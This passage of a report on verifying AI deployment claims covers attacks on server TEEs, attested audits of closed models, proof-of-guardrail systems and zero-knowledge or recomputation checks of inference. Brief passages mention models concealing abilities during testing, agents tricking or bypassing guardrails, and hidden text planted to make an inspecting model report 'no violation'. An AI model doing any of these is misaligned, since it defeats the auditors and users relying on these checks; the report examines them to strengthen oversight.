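*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on server TEEs that uses an interposer built from $159 of parts. The attack works because these chips encrypt data but don't check that it is up to date, a compromise that lets them protect large amounts of memory at reasonable speed. A processor can therefore accept an old value as the current one. On Intel TDX, the researchers used this to make a malicious virtual machine produce a valid report with the digest of a trusted one, in both the default mode and the stricter optional mode. They could also read another customer's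 protected memory, but they showed this only in the default mode, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

Other attacks need no tampering with the memory hardware. The most damaging for older AMD servers came from Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*. AMD had designed its signing keys so that a firmware update would restore trust after a break-in. In simplified form, the secret for firmware version v − 1 is a digest of the secret for version v:

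s(v − 1) = H(s(v)).

Anyone who steals s(3) can compute s(2) and s(1) but can't run H backwards to get s(4), so a customer who insists on version 4 should be safe from that theft. But Shen and Qin extracted the root secret at the top of the chain on EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD processors with SEV-SNP. Every version's secret can be computed from the root, so an attacker who has it can sign reports that claim any firmware version, including ones AMD hasn't yet released. The chip's reports stay suspect even after a firmware update, because updating doesn't replace the root secret.

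Newer AMD chips were also vulnerable. *Mior* (2026) describes an attack that leaves important memory protections switched off while the server appears to start normally. In laboratory tests, researchers at ETH Zurich read and changed a protected virtual machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts. They also made a malicious machine report the digest of a harmless one, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). The attacker must control the hypervisor, the server's start-up firmware and an attached device such as a graphics card, as a company that runs its own AI servers does. *SKYFALL*, published the same week, recovers protected data from traces left in the processor's cache, a small store of recently used data. It took a disk-encryption key from a test machine but didn't produce false reports.

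In TDXRay, researchers inferred sensitive data on Intel servers from patterns of memory use, without decrypting anything.

| Attack | What failed | Chips | What the attacker needs | Chip makers' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, September 2025 | Attestation | Intel SGX with older DDR4 memory | Physical access, under $1,000 | Intel: out of scope |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Attestation on Intel, secrecy on both | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP (Zen 5) | Physical access, under $1,000 | Both: out of scope |
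| TDXRay, April 2026 | Secrecy | Intel TDX | Control of the host's software | Intel: careful programming prevents it |
| Shen and Qin's attack, May 2026 | Attestation | AMD EPYC Milan | Control of the host's software and firmware | AMD acknowledged the flaw that gave them access |
| DDRop, September 2026 | Integrity, plus secrecy and attestation on TDX | Intel TDX and SGX, AMD SEV-SNP, all with DDR5 memory | Control of the software, brief physical access and $159 in parts | Both coordinated the disclosure |
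| Skyfall, November 2026 | Secrecy | AMD EPYC | Control of the hypervisor | AMD issued a processor update and planned firmware for November |
| Mior, November 2026 | Secrecy, integrity and attestation | AMD EPYC 9135 (Zen 5); Zen 3 and 4 possibly affected | Control of the hypervisor and start-up firmware, and a device | AMD issued an update and planned further firmware for December |

"Out of scope" means the chip makers never promised to stop someone with physical access. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that an update can't change how existing processors encrypt memory, so TEE.fail will keep working as long as those servers are in use. AMD gave a similar answer about the side-channel attack, describing the techniques in its notice on *TDXRay* as known, documented and outside what SEV-SNP is meant to prevent. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) leaves the fix to whoever writes the software inside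 the TEE, who can avoid memory access patterns that depend on secrets. For an AI service, that is the company whose claims the customer wants to check.

The AMD updates can help customers only if server operators install them. An attestation report includes the firmware version, so a verifier can reject servers running outdated firmware, but only as long as the reported version is trustworthy.

A customer's data can also go to the wrong machine when no chip is at fault. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes work led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden on attested TLS, which combines attestation with the standard protocol for encrypted connections. A customer can check a genuine server's report and then unknowingly send data to a compromised machine. Sardar's team tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection,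 and none prevented this. The flaw affects WhatsApp's Private Processing and Contrast, a product from Edgeless Systems. Cohere encrypts each request with a key named in the report rather than relying on attested TLS, so the result doesn't automatically apply to its service.

### Trusting the chip maker and the operator

Sceptics think these attacks reflect a deeper problem with attestation, which replaces trust in an AI company with trust in a chip maker. Anyone who has a chip's key, or can certify new keys, can sign a valid report about software that never ran. Outsiders can't inspect how AMD, Intel or NVIDIA make their chips or protect their keys. Gloria Z, who favours using TEEs, considers this the biggest obstacle to relying on them for AI governance and sees open chip designs as the way to address it.

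The Ritual essay goes further and argues that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep the root keys of every processor they ship, though its author admits this is speculation. If it is true, a government could order a chip maker to hand over keys and a cloud company to hand over encrypted data, then combine the two. In 2023 the US government issued more than 11,000 national security letters, which demand records from a company and forbid it to tell the customer.

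The other objection is that the operator may have a reason to cheat. Companies designed these TEEs largely for customers who rent a server and want protection from the cloud company's administrators. But the company making a deployment claim may own the server, and Intel and AMD leave physical security to the operator. That company could buy one Intel server, extract the key in its own office with an attack like TEE.fail, and use it to sign reports for machines anywhere else. The verifier can block this by accepting reports only from listed chips in known locations, and Chuang and colleagues note that several blockchain projects have begun to do so.

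Defenders reply that a determined fraud is much riskier than a quiet change of settings. At a large cloud company, anyone installing an interposer has to get past armed guards and biometric locks, and several employees may know about the fraud. Dionna Glaze, who worked on this technology at Google, argues in remarks quoted in the Ritual essay that one whistleblower could destroy a multi-billion-dollar business. Glaze says "no security layer has ever been bulletproof", so the aim is to make forced disclosure of customers' data too expensive.

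This is a good argument when the AI developer and the data centre belong to different companies, because faking a report would then require both companies to cooperate or an intruder to get into the building. It is weaker when a company like Google serves its own models from its own data centres. Even then, attestation would catch an honest mistake, such as an engineer loading the wrong version of the software, because the digest would change and nobody would have prepared a forgery to hide it.

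For the defence to work, the verifier also has to know where the server is, and many reports don't include that. The Ritual essay compares the three largest cloud companies:

- Google Cloud's reports for rented virtual machines show genuine Intel hardware and the expected firmware, but carry no Google signature tying the chip to a Google building. The essay's author could run the same firmware in a basement and get an identical report.
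- Microsoft's Azure adds a signature showing that the machine is in its cloud, but outsiders can't confirm that the layer of Microsoft software under the customer's system matches its published source code.
- Amazon signs the whole report for its Nitro Enclaves itself. The report is simple to check, but the enclaves lack the memory encryption of Intel's and AMD's designs, and Amazon is the only party vouching for them.

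Intel's proposed remedy, Platform Ownership Endorsement, has a data centre's operator sign a statement that it controls a particular processor. The essay's author expected this to let smaller hosting companies vouch for their machines on equal terms with large ones. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes organisational endorsements that work across TEEs from different makers. Both would make it harder to use a server in a basement, but the customer would have to trust the organisation that signs.

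A customer can rely less on any one company by using several. If an AMD server in one company's data centre and an Intel server in another's both attest to the same model, the customer can send both the same questions and compare the answers, allowing for small numerical differences. Anyone trying to substitute another model unnoticed would have to defeat the checks on both servers. But using more servers also makes it harder to keep data secret, because each one that receives private data, such as a child's recording, is another place it could leak from.

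## Running the audit inside secure hardware

If a toymaker keeps its code and model weights secret, a parent can use an attestation report to check the digest of what the server is running, but not to find out how the model will answer a child.

This problem is older than language models. In 2004, when computer makers were planning to build attestation into ordinary PCs, Sadeghi and Stüble's *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms* argued that people who check a computer rarely care about its exact configuration. They want to know whether it has certain properties, such as complying with privacy law or keeping programs separate from one another. Digests are a poor guide to these properties, because many configurations can have the same property and every software patch produces a new digest. The paper suggested that trusted third parties evaluate configurations and certify their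 properties.

To audit a closed model, a third party would need access to the secret weights or code, and everyone else would have to trust its report. Several projects since 2025 reduce the need for this trust by running the evaluation inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). The hardware signs the result together with a cryptographic digest of the model, so the public can check which model was tested and how it scored without relying on the evaluator's report.

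### Testing a secret model with secret questions

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a protocol for a developer and an auditor who don't trust each other. The developer wants to keep the weights secret, and the auditor wants to keep the test questions secret so that the developer can't train a model on them. The protocol has three stages:

1. **Prepare the model.** The developer can send the encrypted weights to a TEE, which compresses them. The TEE publishes a signed statement linking the digest of the original to the digest of the compressed copy.
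2. **Run the tests.** The developer sends the encrypted model to a new TEE, and the auditor sends the encrypted questions and scoring program. The TEE runs the tests and releases only an overall score. It signs the score together with the digests of the model, questions and program, and publishes the result in a public log.
3. **Answer users.** Another TEE loads the model for public use, but stops if the model's digest doesn't match the log. Each answer comes with a signed statement that ties together the model, its audit score, the user's prompt and the answer.

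The third stage links the safety report to the live model, a link that Abraham and Bucknall found missing at all nine developers. It also helps when the audit has missed something, because a user who got a dangerous answer could show a regulator that the audited model produced it, and the company couldn't dismiss the transcript as a fake.

The prototype ran a compressed version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which couldn't use a GPU. The researchers compared it with the same compressed model on an ordinary processor and with the uncompressed model on a GPU, using 500 prompts for each test.

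| | Processor with TEE | Processor without TEE | GPU without TEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The TEE version was 110 times slower than the GPU and cost 48 times as much per token. At that speed, a talking toy would need 27 seconds to produce a 50-token reply. The paper puts the cost at 21.7 times that of a GPU, but this figure matches the cost of running on the CPU without a TEE. Most of the extra cost came from running without a GPU. The TEE itself made the model about 10% slower and roughly doubled the cost, because it required renting a larger machine.

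The TEE doesn't explain the lower accuracy either, since the compressed model scored about the same without one. But the original model scored 7.5 percentage points higher on general knowledge, and that gap exposes a weakness in the protocol. A developer can have the compressed copy audited and then serve the original, using the signed link between them to argue that the audit still applies. The two models gave almost the same number of toxic replies (12 and 13 out of 500), but a sample that small could easily miss a real difference. A cautious regulator would accept only an audit of the exact weights the developer serves.

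The audit also has to cover the model's standing instructions, because the same weights can behave very differently with different instructions. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposes a design for public agencies that use a language model to help score grant applications. Its signed record identifies the prompt template and scoring criteria as well as the model. Bicakci stresses that the record can show that the agency used the declared model and criteria, but not that the score was fair.

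### Google's double-blind tests

An audit can avoid the slow processor by using a GPU's protected mode. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced that outside organisations had tested one of Google's closed models this way. Neither side was supposed to see the other's secrets.

The technical report *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes two tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on an NVIDIA H100 GPU. AVERI, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, used prompts from the benchmarking group MLCommons that no model had ever processed. These prompts covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts about harmful content in Singapore. An earlier trial, run in 2024 by the UK's AI Safety Institute and Anthropic, used only GPT-2, an old public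 model, and five rows of a dataset.

A company's software for running a model can be as secret as the weights, but an auditor who can't read it can't tell whether it copies the test questions somewhere. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side hide parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the TEE. Each side reviews the visible code, and nothing runs until both approve it.

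The pilot didn't fully achieve this. Rewriting Gemini's software to use only open-source functions would have taken too much work, so AVERI agreed to proceed with some code that nobody outside Google could inspect. Outsiders couldn't rebuild the operating system and get the same digest, because the build uses private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report.

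Google therefore supplied the model, some of the uninspected code, the data centre and the attestation service. Isaac and colleagues write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The pilot is good evidence that the prompts wouldn't leak into Google's training data by accident, but AVERI still had to trust Google not to cheat deliberately.

The technical report gives no test scores, so the public can't use it to judge how safe the model is. The procedure also ends when the TEE releases the results and shuts down, so it doesn't link the tested weights to the Gemini service that customers use. The third stage of Schnabl and colleagues' protocol would add that link. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review, rather than computing power, were the main obstacles to doing more such tests.

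### Giving auditors a view inside the model

The audits described so far score a model's answers, which may not reveal some faults. For example, a model might conceal an ability during testing or retain dangerous knowledge that its developer tried to remove. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argued in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* that outside evaluators need secure access to a model's internals to find such problems.

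*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes giving auditors access to the model inside a trusted execution environment. A standard interface would let them measure its internal activity without seeing the raw weights. A separate system would limit what they could take away, since detailed measurements might reveal the developer's trade secrets.

Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank where Tlaie worked, tested how much such access would slow a model down. It ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, on eight GPUs in servers from Tinfoil. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026), written by Tinfoil staff, reports that the TEE made the model 6.7% slower in ordinary use and 33.4% slower when a tool was recording its internal activity.

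Most of the extra delay comes from encrypting messages between the main processor and the GPUs. Normally, the processor tells a GPU to replay a recorded sequence of operations, which takes one instruction per token. The measuring tool can't work during a replay, so the processor has to send hundreds of separate instructions per token over the encrypted link. McCann-Sayles and Verma expect that a redesigned tool could avoid some of this delay by turning off replay only for the parts of the model being examined.

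An audit can tolerate a slowdown of a third because it doesn't have to answer customers in real time. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* concludes that the TEEs are ready for production, but that someone still has to build and validate the measuring interface. OpenMined's *Enabling Better AI Audits with Privacy‑Enhancing Technologies* (2026), the programme for a November event in Brussels, lists a proposal for a European pilot and a discussion with staff from the EU's AI Office.

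### Auditing secret server software

A well-behaved model can still run on a server that secretly stores every conversation. Anyone can check for this if the server's code is public. For servers whose code is secret, Imamura proposes running two public programs, each in a trusted execution environment (TEE). One builds the server software from the secret source code, and the other audits that same source code.

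Let S be the source code and C the build settings, and let H compute a digest. The builder produces the finished program, whose digest is b, and signs

(H(S), H(C), b).

The auditing program runs the agreed checks on S and signs

(H(S), H(C), audit settings, verdict).

Later, the live server sends the customer a fresh attestation report that contains a digest m. The customer checks that all three signatures are valid, that H(S) and H(C) are the same in both certificates, and that m = b. If every check passes, the server is running a program built from the source code that received the verdict, and the customer has confirmed this without seeing the code or the program.

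How much the verdict proves depends on the check. A mathematical proof about the code holds under its stated assumptions, while a test that runs the code on random inputs can show only that nothing went wrong during that session. For a toymaker that claims to keep no recordings, the most useful check would trace whether audio can reach a disk or an unapproved address. The tool might miss a route, but the company couldn't alter its findings.

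Imamura's working demonstration, which is much more limited, runs a syntax check and the security scanner Bandit on a Python script inside an Intel TEE, then signs the results. It doesn't connect the results to a live server. The design could also certify a closed model's weights, with a benchmark score as the verdict and no build step. Zero-knowledge proofs could replace the TEEs in principle, but Imamura considers them far too slow for work like building software.

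A developer can also run many audits and show customers only the good results. Trask and colleagues mention an AI company that tested 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and then published the best. Suppose a model that deserves to fail has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck. A developer who tries 27 such models has a 75% chance of getting at least one pass:

1 − 0.95²⁷ ≈ 0.75.

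Imamura recommends that customers specify which audits they require. This stops a developer from choosing an easy test, but the developer can still submit many versions of a model to a hard one. If the auditor keeps the questions secret and has to take part in every run, as in Schnabl and colleagues' protocol, the auditor can count the attempts and publish the number.

The certificates also have gaps that an auditor needs to cover separately. The server may load other code when it starts, and that code can change without changing b. Cheap physical attacks can also forge attestation reports, so Imamura wants a neutral company, such as a cloud provider with no stake in the result, to host the builder and auditor. Google's pilot didn't meet this condition.

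### Proving that a filter ran

A toymaker might make a narrower claim, that every reply passes through a particular safety filter. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built a system to prove this for AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks with tools such as web search. A public program containing the guardrail handles everything that enters or leaves the developer's private agent. For each reply, the TEE signs the public program's digest together with

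H(x, r),

where x is the user's message and r is the reply. The user can then check that this program handled this exact exchange. The researchers tried changing the guardrail's code, the signed report and the reply, and the check caught all 210 attempts.

The TEE made the agent's replies and the guardrail's checks 25% to 38% slower. Signing added about 0.1 seconds, and verifying a signature took 0.005 seconds. The rented machine cost only about $138 a month, though that was 18.5 times the $7.50 for a machine that could run the agent without a TEE.

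Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise such a proof as proof of safety, because the guardrail can run and still make a mistake. If it misses an unsafe reply, the proof that comes with that reply is still valid. In their tests, Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, caught only 54% of unsafe examples, and 41% of the examples it flagged were harmless.

The guardrail must be public so that users can check its digest, but this also lets a dishonest developer practise getting around it. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that tricks its guardrail and then gives misleading advice with a valid proof attached. An agent that can run commands inside the TEE might even bypass the guardrail altogether. Jin and colleagues suggest letting the developer add only text instructions to the public program, and advise users to insist on guardrails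 that independent researchers have tested thoroughly.

Part of the guardrail also ran outside the TEE in these experiments. The public program sent text to Llama Guard through OpenRouter, and the agent used GPT-5.1 through another outside service. The signature shows that the program sent a request for a safety check, but the user has to trust OpenRouter to have run Llama Guard. Running Llama Guard inside the TEE would fix this but would require a much more powerful machine.

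### A language model that inspects private records

Some claims are hard to test with a benchmark or a code scanner. To check "we never train on children's conversations", for example, an inspector might have to read training records, code and staff messages that the company won't hand over. One proposal is to have an open-weight language model read them inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) and report only the answer to an agreed question.

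The company and the auditor would first sign a plan listing the records, the model's exact instructions and the permitted output. If the output is one yes or no a week, at most 52 bits leave the TEE in a year, about as much as six typed characters. The company can therefore show the model very sensitive records without revealing much to the auditor. An ordinary program can replace the language model for simple questions, such as whether any transcript in a database is more than 90 days old.

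If the model wrongly reports a violation, the company could appeal without publishing its records. It would submit more evidence to the TEE, again under instructions that both sides have signed.

Deliberate deception is harder to deal with. Because the model's weights are public, the company could test inputs on its own copy until it found hidden text that made the model answer "no violation". Grant applicants have a similar incentive to hide instructions in their proposals. Bicakci's design removes invisible text before the model reads a proposal and records anything that looks like an instruction. The same steps would help here, but they wouldn't catch every trick.

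The company could also leave out incriminating records, since the TEE can check only the files it receives. Connecting the TEE directly to the company's systems would make this harder, but a human auditor would still have to visit occasionally to check that the TEE remained connected to the systems the company actually used.

### A worked example for a talking toy

These methods could work together. Suppose a toymaker rents a closed model from a developer, which runs it in TEEs at another company's data centre. The toymaker claims that a tested model produces every reply, a filter checks each reply, and the server keeps no recordings. An auditor has tested the model under the toymaker's instructions with 3,000 secret conversations and found no serious failures.

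| Link in the chain | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The test conversations resemble what children say | Assumed | The auditor wrote them, perhaps from real transcripts |
| This exact model passed all 3,000 | Attested | The TEE signed the score with the model's digest |
| The developer didn't submit many versions until one passed | Assumed | The auditor could count and publish the attempts |
| The agreed code check found no route from audio to storage | Attested | The TEE signed the verdict with the digest of the source code |
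| The check would have found such a route | Assumed | Analysis tools can miss things |
| The server is running the audited code, model, instructions and filter | Attested | A fresh report covers the digest of each |
| The filter stops the model's remaining mistakes | Assumed | The signature shows only that the filter ran |
| Nobody has stolen a signing key from the chips | Assumed | A neutral data centre makes theft harder |
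| The toy sends audio only to this server | Assumed | A laboratory could examine the firmware and record the traffic |
| An adult is supervising the child | Assumed | The TEEs have no information about the room |

If the model has no failures in 3,000 independent conversations, the rule of three puts its failure rate below about 0.1%. If children had 50,000 conversations a day with the toys, as many as 50 conversations a day could still go badly, with or without the attestation.

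Running the audit this way does make changes to the model visible. If the developer replaced the model a month later, the new model's digest would no longer match the one in the audit, and the toy could refuse to answer until the new version passed. The auditor could reuse the same questions, because the developer would never have seen them. FoloToy, by contrast, could read about its bear's failures before PIRG's retest.

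## Proofs and recomputation that tie an answer to a hidden model

Attestation of the model behind a talking toy is only as trustworthy as the signing keys in the server's chips. A cryptographic proof doesn't depend on those keys. The company publishes a short value computed from its secret weights, then attaches to each answer a proof that those weights produced it. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting a chip maker. Trusted execution environments (TEEs) are much faster, though, and until recently proofs were far too slow for large models.

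### Committing to secret weights

The published value is called a commitment. In the notation of *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, the company computes it from the weights m and a secret random number ρ:

c = Commit(m; ρ).

A good commitment hides the weights, so c reveals nothing about them. It also binds the company, which can't find a second set of weights that gives the same c. Hiding requires the random number. Without it, anyone who guessed that a toymaker's "own" model was really a public one could compute the public model's value and compare it with c.

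A commitment by itself says nothing about how good the model is. An auditor who has tested the model can sign the commitment, and each later answer then needs a proof that the committed weights produced it. Such a proof system should have these properties:

- **Completeness:** if the claim is true and both sides follow the rules, the verifier accepts it.
- **Soundness:** if the claim is false, the prover has almost no chance of getting the verifier to accept it.
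- **Zero knowledge:** the verifier learns nothing except that the claim is true.

### A model with two weights

Suppose a toymaker has a very simple filter with two secret weights, w₁ and w₂. It counts the rude words (x₁) and dangerous objects (x₂) in a message and computes a score:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂.

The weights are 3 and 2. To commit to each weight w, the toymaker picks a secret random number r and publishes

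C = 2ʷ × 3ʳ mod 23,

where "mod 23" means the remainder after division by 23. With r₁ = 5 and r₂ = 7, the two commitments are C₁ = 12 and C₂ = 8.

A message with two rude words and one dangerous object scores 8. The toymaker sends this score together with R = r₁x₁ + r₂x₂ = 17. The verifier, who knows the message but not the weights, checks whether

C₁^x₁ × C₂^x₂ = 2^y × 3^R (mod 23).

Both sides equal 2, so the verifier accepts. The check works because multiplying powers adds their exponents, which combines the hidden weights the same way the filter does.

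An honest toymaker always passes, so the scheme is complete. It isn't sound with numbers this small, because the toymaker could claim a score of 7 and find by trial and error that R = 2 also passes. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody knows a practical way to find a false R. The scheme is zero-knowledge for this one message, because R mixes two random numbers and the verifier learns nothing from it about the weights beyond what the score reveals. But scores for two suitable messages give two equations with two unknowns, which anyone can solve to find the weights. A zero-knowledge proof doesn't stop a model's answers from revealing information about its weights.

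A language model has billions of weights in many layers, and its layers do more than add and multiply. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes how proof systems handle both the size and the other operations. For an operation such as "block the message if the score is above 5", the system lists all valid input-output pairs in a table, then proves that the pair it used is in the table. For long sums, it uses a protocol called sumcheck. In each round the verifier sends a random challenge and the remaining problem halves, so a sum of a million terms takes about 20 rounds.

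### How long proofs take

Proving that a hidden model produced an answer takes much more computation than producing the answer. AI chips are built for fast, low-precision multiplication, but proofs need exact arithmetic and must account for every intermediate number. For *Sable*, Solberg (2026) counted about 600 billion intermediate numbers when a 32-billion-weight model processed one 16,384-token text.

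The table's figures for zkLLM and Attestable come from Xia and colleagues, and those for FlashProve and Sable come from Solberg. The ZK-DeepSeek figures come from Wang (2025), *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*. The systems ran on different hardware with texts of different lengths, so small differences between their figures mean little.

| System | Model | Proving time or speed | Proof size |
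|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, 2024 | 13 billion weights | 2.6 tokens per second | Under 200 kB |
| ZK-DeepSeek, November 2025 | DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion | 204,138 seconds for one matrix multiplication | 32–36 kB |
| Attestable, August 2026 | Gemma 4, 31 billion | 53 tokens per second | 4.4–7.9 MB |
| FlashProve, November 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion | 111 tokens per second | 18.8 MB |
| Sable, November 2026 | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 44 tokens per second | 135 MB |

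Wang worked with the largest model but timed only individual components, on a workstation. Proving one matrix multiplication for a 24-token text took more than two days. Attestable's system was limited to texts of about 16,000 tokens at launch, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*.

Proving a 4,096-token sequence with Sable took 92.5 seconds on one GPU and cost 6.4 cents. Sable's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as the computation they cover. If the talking toy had 50,000 conversations of that length each day, proving them all would cost $3,200 a day.

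However, Sable isn't zero-knowledge, because each proof reveals a little about the weights. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal them all, and the toymaker would reach that number in less than ten hours. Solberg therefore presents the system as a tool for auditors of open-weight models, who can also handle large proofs that take 19 seconds to check.

In September 2026, before the last two systems in the table appeared, Ansari rated zero-knowledge proofs of inference as "requires R&D", a grade for technology roughly five to ten years away. None of the four vendors in the study (Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI) offered them, and Ansari judged them orders of magnitude too expensive for commercial use. That timescale now looks pessimistic, but generating a proof would still take dozens of times as much computing power as generating the answer.

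According to Ansari, Anthropic and Google offer a much weaker kind of evidence. They sign some of a model's reasoning so that their own services can recognise it if a customer sends it back. The signature shows that the text came from the provider unaltered, but not which model produced it, because a provider could sign any model's output.

### Anthropic's "provable inference"

Anthropic publicly committed to building a prototype of "provable inference", which would make outputs "attributable to a specific set of model weights". The quotation comes from *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a May meeting about verifying AI development. Six months after the meeting, Anthropic published FlashProve and a post on its progress towards provable inference.

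Unlike Sable, FlashProve hides the weights. Its protocol has also been proved complete, sound and zero-knowledge using Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The software that implements the protocol has been tested but not proved correct.

FlashProve's speed in the table, 111 tokens per second, counts all the text it processes. According to Solberg, it works on 1,024-token stretches of text, and by default each proof confirms only the one token that follows. A batch of 24 stretches takes about 220 seconds, and confirming a 50-token reply in this mode would take 50 proofs. An optional mode checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. FlashProve also doesn't check random sampling or detect when the provider has cut a reply short, while Sable's proofs cover both.

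Anthropic has therefore produced the prototype it promised, but the demonstration used a public model made by Meta. The demonstration gives Claude's customers no way to check which weights produce the answers they receive.

### The model in the proof and the model in service

Most of these systems prove the output of a slightly different model from the one a company would normally serve. Ordinary models use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after each step, so the order of additions affects the result. With three significant digits, for example, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 is 100 if the computer adds from left to right, because each 0.4 is rounded away, but 101 if it adds the two small numbers first. GPUs may change the order depending on how many requests they are handling, and a tiny difference can change a word in the answer and then everything after it.

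Sable avoids this by converting the model to exact integer arithmetic, which reduces its accuracy somewhat. The integer version of Qwen2.5 and the 16-bit original disagreed on the most likely token at 13.7% of positions, and the integer version scored 81.8% on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, compared with 83.2% for the original. A company that uses Sable has to serve the integer version, or the proof will describe a model that its customers don't use.

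Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, tries to prove the ordinary floating-point model instead. The provider commits to its real weights and hidden instructions, records the calculation as it runs, and later proves that randomly chosen blocks of it are correct to within a rounding tolerance. If a fraction σ of the computation is wrong, k sampled blocks all miss it with probability

(1 − σ)ᵏ.

With σ at one half, Song samples 105 blocks from each of three groups. The chance that all 105 in a group miss is 1 in 2¹⁰⁵. The odds need to be this low because a dishonest provider can redraw the sample in private until it gets a lucky one. Even after 2⁶⁴ attempts, its chance of success would be only about 1 in 2⁴¹.

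Under these default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass. Lowering the threshold to 10% would take 2,073 samples instead of 315 and about 6.6 times as much proving work. Song's proof for a model with only 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds on a GPU, so the method is still far from handling the largest closed models.

### Checking one path through the network

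Another way to save work is to check only part of the calculation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) reduced proving time from minutes to milliseconds by checking a single random path through the network.

The provider first commits to its weights. For each answer, it also commits to the activation of every neuron, which is the number that neuron passes on. The verifier then picks a random neuron in the last layer, and the provider reveals its activation, the activations that feed into it and the weights that connect them. The verifier checks that

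aⱼ = φ(Σᵢ wᵢⱼaᵢ),

where aⱼ is the activation of the chosen neuron, the sum covers the neurons that feed into it, and φ is a fixed non-linear function. This is the toymaker's filter with one extra step. The verifier then picks one of the neurons in the sum and repeats the check, until the path reaches the user's input.

The researchers first considered checking a single neuron anywhere in the network, but two models often behave almost identically in their early layers. A full path always includes the late layers, where the differences appear, and ends at an input that the provider can't change.

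In tests on an image classifier and on Llama-2-7B, every path distinguished the promised model from the substitute. Attempts to forge activations that would pass, using three methods and millions of paths, all failed. This is good evidence that the method catches a provider that simply runs a cheaper model, but a more skilful forgery might still work. If a provider changes one neuron in a layer of N, a random path has only a 1/N chance of including it.

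Whether this is acceptable depends on how many answers the verifier can check and what happens to a provider that gets caught. For a layer of 4,096 neurons, the verifier would need to check about 12,300 altered answers to have a 95% chance of catching one. A customer who makes millions of requests could do this. Cheating also stops paying if

d × F > s,

where d is the chance of detection per answer, F is the penalty and s is the saving. If a provider saves a tenth of a cent per answer and d is 1/4,096, any penalty above about $4.10 is enough, as long as someone checks every answer.

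Path checks are much less suitable for settling a dispute over a single answer, such as whether a particular model told a child where to find matches. They are also a poor fit for closed models, because each check reveals some of the weights. Anchuri and colleagues suggest ways to add zero knowledge, which would make the proofs slower.

### Rerunning a sample of answers

If a trusted auditor already has the weights, the simplest check is to run the model again. The provider logs its requests and answers and publishes a commitment to the log. The auditor then recomputes a random sample of the entries. Because the provider commits before it learns which entries the auditor will pick, it can't correct them afterward.

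Rerunning a random sample of answers takes far less computation than proving every answer, since rerunning 1% of them adds only about 1% to the total. It can also detect partial substitution efficiently. If another model produced 10% of the answers, and a rerun always reveals this, 29 random reruns have a 95% chance of finding at least one substituted answer. Tests that use only outputs need far more answers to detect 10% substitution.

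Because of rounding differences, a rerun may not reproduce an answer exactly, even if the answer came from the claimed model. The auditor therefore feeds the model the original text, rather than having it write a new answer, and checks at each position whether it would produce the same next token. That way, a mismatch at one position can't affect the checks at later ones.

In Solberg's measurements, a copy of Qwen3-32B compressed to eight bits had the same most likely token as the 16-bit original at 94.8% of positions. In 2,000 tokens, the auditor would therefore expect about 104 disagreements. If two machines both running the original disagreed at 0.5% of positions (a figure chosen for illustration), the auditor would expect only about ten, so a threshold of 40 would easily separate the two cases.

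Comparing intermediate numbers is more sensitive than comparing tokens. Song measured rounding errors in honest runs of five models, covering 1.85 million blocks of the main calculations and 1.96 million rows of other operations, and none fell outside the tolerance. If the blocks were independent, the false-alarm rate would be below about 1.6 per million blocks, so an auditor who checked 315 blocks per answer would wrongly reject at most about one honest answer in 2,000. When Song compressed the model, blocks making up 68% of the computation fell outside the tolerance. An auditor checking ten random blocks would miss the compression about once in 90,000 tries.

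Providers can also reduce the noise itself by using software that always adds numbers in the same order. The AI company Thinking Machines reports that this reduces speed by about 5%. At the May workshop, Roy Rinberg of Harvard University presented a recomputation prototype that overcomes the problem of varying outputs. Rinberg was later the first-listed author of Anthropic's November post on provable inference.

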